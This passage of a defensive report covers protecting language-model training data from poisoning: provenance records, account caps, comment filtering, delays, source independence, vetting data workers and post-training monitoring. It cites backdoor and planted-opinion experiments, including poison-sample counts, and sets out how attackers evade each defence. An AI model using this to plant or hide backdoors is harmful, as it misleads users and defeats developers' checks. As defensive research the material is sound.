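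Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tested how much of this work software could do from public text. They collected 23,610 past investigations and kept 13,549, partly because the accounts in many of the others had made too few edits. In each of 1,355 test cases, their model learned from the edits of the group's most active account. Its only input was the article's title and the short note that editors can leave about a change. It then had to pick out edits by the same person's other accounts from ordinary edits to the same articles.

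The model had a precision of 69% and a recall of 71%, and it did about as well on the smallest cases as on larger ones. But about a third of the edits in the data came from sockpuppets. If only 1% did and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to roughly 4%. The model also needs at least ten edits from the main account, so it couldn't help against a group that uses each account once. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that it can't replace human investigators, though it could suggest cases for them to examine.

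Reddit has published totals but no comparable test. In July 2026 it announced that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, which it attributed to better tools rather than a meaningful rise in spam. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the systems also blocked 23 million views of spam and revoked close to two million inauthentic votes a day. Users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg, or than in the previous three months, according to Engadget.

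Reddit now checks for suspicious signals when someone opens an account, and it uses language models to look for subtle signs of coordination. It also labels permitted automated accounts "App", according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. Suspicious accounts may have to prove that a human runs them, according to a consultancy's blog post, *Reddit Is Labeling AI Bots* (Bowling, 2026), but a troll farm's staff would pass that check.

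Reddit's totals don't show how much spam it missed. The fall in exposure is also a poor guide for AI developers, because it measures what people saw rather than what crawlers collected.

Marketers have already adapted. Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM helps brands get into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the firm's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of them. Ahmed responds by continuing to post new material. Some clients have also founded their own subreddits (Reddit forums), which makes them the moderators. This removes an important check, since volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025.

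An undisclosed academic experiment on one Reddit forum gives a rough idea of what a platform fails to block. The researchers tried to run 34 accounts that posted AI-written comments. Reddit hid the posts of 21 accounts within two weeks, but the other 13 kept posting. The forum's moderators counted about 1,700 comments in total. Reddit therefore stopped most of the accounts but still left room for a low-volume campaign.

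### What a developer could do

The table lists seven ways a developer could use provenance as a defence. No experiment found so far has compared models trained with and without one of these measures to see whether it stops a human-written campaign.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost | Attacker's likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep account and time records | Tested on social media data, not on a training corpus | Privacy | Use each account once |
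| Cap each account, site or cluster | Theory only | Loses prolific honest writers | Open more accounts |
| Treat comments separately | Proposed only | Loses useful discussion | Move to forums, wikis or blogs |
| Compare snapshots of a page | Proposed only | Loses updates and corrections | Post early and wait |
| Delay new text | Calculated from Wikipedia's edit history | Older data | Write posts that nobody reports |
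| Require independent sources | Related method tested in fine-tuning | Loses local and specialist knowledge | Use more sites |
| Vet and cross-check data workers | Official advice, no test found | Several people for each task | Place several workers |

The first measure is to keep a record of the source, author and date of each text, which makes most of the other measures possible. OpenAI and Google's parent company have content deals with Reddit. A developer with such a deal could ask for an account code, a posting time and a thread number with each text, and keep them through every later processing step. At 40 bytes a text, the records for 260 million documents would take up only about 10 gigabytes.

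Records would also help after somebody else exposes a campaign. If Reddit bans 60 accounts, a developer with account codes can delete everything those accounts wrote before the next training run. A developer with only plain text has to search for the posts by their content and will probably miss some. Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from the US, Britain and New Zealand similarly advise organisations to log the path that data takes through an AI system in a signed database that nobody can alter unnoticed (ASD's ACSC, 2025).

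### A cap on each account

A cap limits how much any one account can contribute on a subject. Suppose a campaign used 100 accounts to put 500 posts about the Harrow kettle in a forum archive, five from each account. The developer keeps one post per account, then runs software that finds half of the campaign's accounts and deletes their posts. The table compares this campaign with one that posted once from each of 500 accounts.

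| | 100 accounts, five posts each | 500 accounts, one post each |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 500 | 500 |
| Left after the cap | 100 | 500 |
| Left after finding half the accounts | 50 | 250 |

The cap removes 80% of the first campaign and none of the second. The second campaign is left with 250 texts, the number that worked in the gibberish experiment, although kettle posts would be much shorter than those documents. Even this result overstates how well the defence works, because software has much less evidence to judge an account that has posted only once. If the software found 10% of the single-use accounts, 450 posts would remain.

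The cap still makes the attacker's work harder. Once a group's 100 accounts reach the cap, writing more posts doesn't help, so the group has to keep opening new accounts, as Secondary Infektion's operators did.

The developer should look for related accounts before applying the cap, because the four posts the cap deletes from each account may contain the links or posting times that connect that account to the others. Once the software finds a cluster, the developer could treat it as a single account instead of deleting it. That would leave 51 posts from the first campaign instead of 50, but would do much less harm if the cluster turned out to be a group of sincere friends.

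Developers can also cap the number of documents they take from each website. If the cap were one document per site and subject, the fake think tank that published about a hundred reports on one site would get only one into the training data. The same cap would exclude much of Wikipedia, so developers would have to exempt trusted sites, and attackers would then target those.

How well a cap works also depends on how the developer defines a subject. A cap on posts about "kitchen appliances" is too broad and would delete honest posts about toasters, while a separate cap for every product name requires software that recognises the names. A per-subject cap would do little against a backdoor whose trigger appears in posts about unrelated subjects. A cap on everything an account writes would stop such a backdoor, but it would delete far more honest text.

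Caps are weakest on subjects that nobody else discusses. Even 50 surviving posts could be all the corpus contains about the Harrow kettle. Qiao and Valiant note that no method can reliably recover the truth once half or more of the sources are malicious, because the honest and dishonest sides look the same from outside. They mention adding a small amount of verified data as one way around this. For the kettle, that might be a single laboratory test of boiling times.

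### Comments, snapshots and delay

Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the rest of a page. The developer could delete the comments before extracting the text, or keep them but apply stricter rules to them on quality and age. A milder version would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

Deleting comments would close the route that Graf and colleagues measured, wherever the software recognised them. It should recognise most of them, because 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress. A change to WordPress's default settings could therefore also protect many websites at once. When the researchers set up private copies of WordPress with the default settings, the sites accepted comments without a login.

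Removing comments doesn't work for forums, where the comments are the content. It would also remove the corrections that readers leave under inaccurate articles. Nobody has measured how much worse a model gets when it is trained without comments. A developer could find out with fairly little compute by training two small models, one with comments and one without.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. If an article from 2019 gains a comment about kettles in 2026, the developer can treat the new text as riskier than the old. A simpler method may be to keep the oldest copy from each cluster of near-identical pages, instead of the newest, as the Olmo developers did. This would drop most late comments with no extra software, but it would also drop genuine updates and miss any comment that appeared before the first crawl.

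Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons for Reddit. In August 2025, Willison (2025) noted that Reddit would stop the Internet Archive, which saves old copies of web pages, from storing posts, comments and profiles. Reddit said AI companies had been collecting its data from the archive. A developer with a licence could still ask Reddit for the history.

Third, the developer can use dates to leave new text out for a few weeks and then fetch the page again, which gives moderators time to delete spam. The second fetch is essential because the old copy would still contain whatever the moderators had deleted.

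The best figures on waiting come from the researchers who timed Wikipedia's snapshots. Of the edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually reverted, about 50% were gone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding a snapshot for a day would therefore cut this kind of vandalism to about a fifth. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from an edit that lasts two and a half hours, the average time editors take to catch vandalism:

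1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Neither figure includes edits that no one reverts, and paid opinions may survive far longer than vandalism. No developer could wait the five years that Secondary Infektion went unidentified. But a one-month delay would have little downside, since web data is often many months old by the time a model is released.

### Asking for a second source

A developer could give less weight to a claim until several independent sources make it. In fine-tuning, Narang and colleagues tested a similar method, which dropped habits learned from only one source. On the web, software would have to detect that two differently worded posts make the same claim, and then determine whether their sources are independent.

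The second step is harder. A simple count of domains would treat each of the Pravda network's websites as a separate source. Secondary Infektion placed the same story on three unrelated sites, which look about as independent as sites can. A developer could count domains as one source if they share an owner or keep publishing the same stories, but the software would have little to match if a group wrote every post separately.

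The rule would also penalise much of what is worth learning. A village newspaper may be the only source on a flood, and one engineer's blog may be the only place that explains an obscure fault. The rule makes more sense for claims that somebody profits from, such as product recommendations, than for the whole corpus.

### People paid to write training data

Post-training data comes from fewer people, so a developer can know who they are. The joint guidance advises organisations to guard against insiders and to have each person who changes a dataset, including human feedback data, sign the change digitally. After finding one bad example, the developer can then use the signature to find everything else the same person wrote, although a signature doesn't show that the work is honest.

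Cross-checking works best for simple judgements, such as which of two answers is better. Suppose that 5% of workers are malicious and always vote the same wrong way. If three randomly chosen workers judge each pair, the malicious ones have a majority with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Taking the majority vote of three workers on each pair cuts the attacker's influence from 5% of judgements to less than 1%, at three times the cost. This estimate doesn't hold if the malicious workers can arrange to judge the same pairs. Choosing the three workers from different firms would make that harder.

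Workers who write whole conversations are harder to check, because a colleague who reads a natural-looking example may see nothing wrong with it. Small numbers of poisoned examples also matter more at this stage. In the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 were enough even in a dataset of 100,000. Keeping every worker below 50 examples in a dataset that size would take more than 2,000 workers. Muhamed and colleagues needed only nine well-chosen examples, though in a much smaller dataset.

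The developer could instead treat each firm as one source and apply the method of Narang and colleagues. Background checks might deter some people, but no study found so far has measured whether vetting data workers reduces poisoning.

### Sincere groups, satire and small languages

All these measures can penalise honest people. A patients' group may ask its members to describe the same side effect in the same week, so its posts will share a subject, a date and perhaps a link. Unlike a poisoning campaign, the group has real members who believe what they write and don't hide who organised them, but a training corpus records none of this. Even people who study the subject disagree about what counts as poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on your perspective.

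Developers can avoid some of this problem by deciding how many times to count a group without first judging whether it is sincere. Counting coordinated posts as one source limits a troll farm's influence and keeps the patients' account in the corpus, although it undercounts the patients. Deletion makes more sense when there is outside evidence of deception, such as a platform's ban or a forged document.

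Satire needs a different rule. Reddit leaves r/PoisonAI alone because its human readers can see the joke, but a developer can exclude the forum by name, much as the TildeOpen developers excluded the Pravda network. The forum is easy to identify because it states its purpose openly. The developer would also have to trace where its stories went, since another site repeated the one about rabies as news without saying it was satire. Excluding all satire would be a mistake, because a model that never reads any may be worse at recognising it.

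Human moderators already make mistakes of this kind. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes moderating AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. The moderators have banned real people they mistook for bots. Users also accuse each other of using AI, and the accused are often people with disabilities or people learning English. One of the accused was a famous historian who had long contributed to the forum.

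AskHistorians has an appeals system, but Gilbert has still seen people leave after a false accusation. If a training filter deleted someone's text, the author would never find out and couldn't appeal. Rules that favour old accounts would also shut out newcomers and people who change names for safety, and the filter would make the same mistake in every forum at once.

Limits on posts per account could do the most harm to data in small languages, because a few people may write most of what is online in them. Suppose a forum has 400 posts about a local craft, 300 from one teacher and 100 from people who posted once. A cap of one post per account leaves 101 posts. A softer rule could keep about √n posts from an account that wrote n, so 17 of the teacher's posts would remain instead of one. But the same rule would leave the first kettle campaign with about 224 posts instead of 100, before the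 developer searches for related accounts. It might be better to ask speakers of the language and then exempt the teacher, which takes time but not much computing.

Keeping records of authors can put them at risk. Raszewski and De Kock point out that some editors use a second account for safety when they work on politically contentious articles, and that people have gone to prison for editing Wikipedia. Software that links accounts could expose these editors. Replacing usernames with codes protects authors less than it seems to, because anyone can search for a sentence and find who wrote it. Partly for this reason, Raszewski and De Kock left the usernames in their dataset and promised to remove anyone who asked. EU data protection law also treats coded records as personal data if their holder can link them back to people.

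A platform could reduce this risk by looking for related accounts itself and giving the developer only a cluster number for each post. The developer could then apply caps without knowing who anyone was. However, the developer would have to trust the platform's judgement, and the platform has a commercial interest in its data looking clean.

### Watching what the finished model does

Some poison will get past these defences, so the last chance to stop it is after training. Ordinary performance tests are little use for detecting it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished poisoned agents also did about as well as a clean one on ordinary command-line tasks.

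Checking each action is more promising because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. In this case, a rule outside the model could stop the agent from downloading and running a script unless the user approves the address. Approving a script once would not be enough, because the attacker can change what the address serves. The researchers didn't test such a rule, and it would interrupt some legitimate software installations. An attacker who knew the rule could choose a harmful action it allows, so it would work best alongside strict limits on what the agent can reach.

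Planted opinions are harder to block, since recommending a kettle is normal for a chatbot. A developer can check answers against a trusted body of facts where one exists, as Alber and colleagues did in medicine. For products, a developer could count how often each version of a model recommends each brand and investigate sudden rises.

The company running a widely used chatbot has an advantage over outside testers because it can use the chatbot's answers to real users. Detecting the small shift that remained in the Citroën experiment would take more than 7,000 answers from each version. Real users may ask about cars that often in a day, but they may never ask about an obscure village in Ukraine. A sudden rise could also mean that a company has launched a very good product, so someone would have to check.

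If the recommendation turns out to be planted, the developer can instruct the model not to repeat it or train the model on corrected answers. Training on corrected answers greatly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. The planted posts would still be in the corpus, though, and the developer would need the account records to find the rest of them before training the next model.
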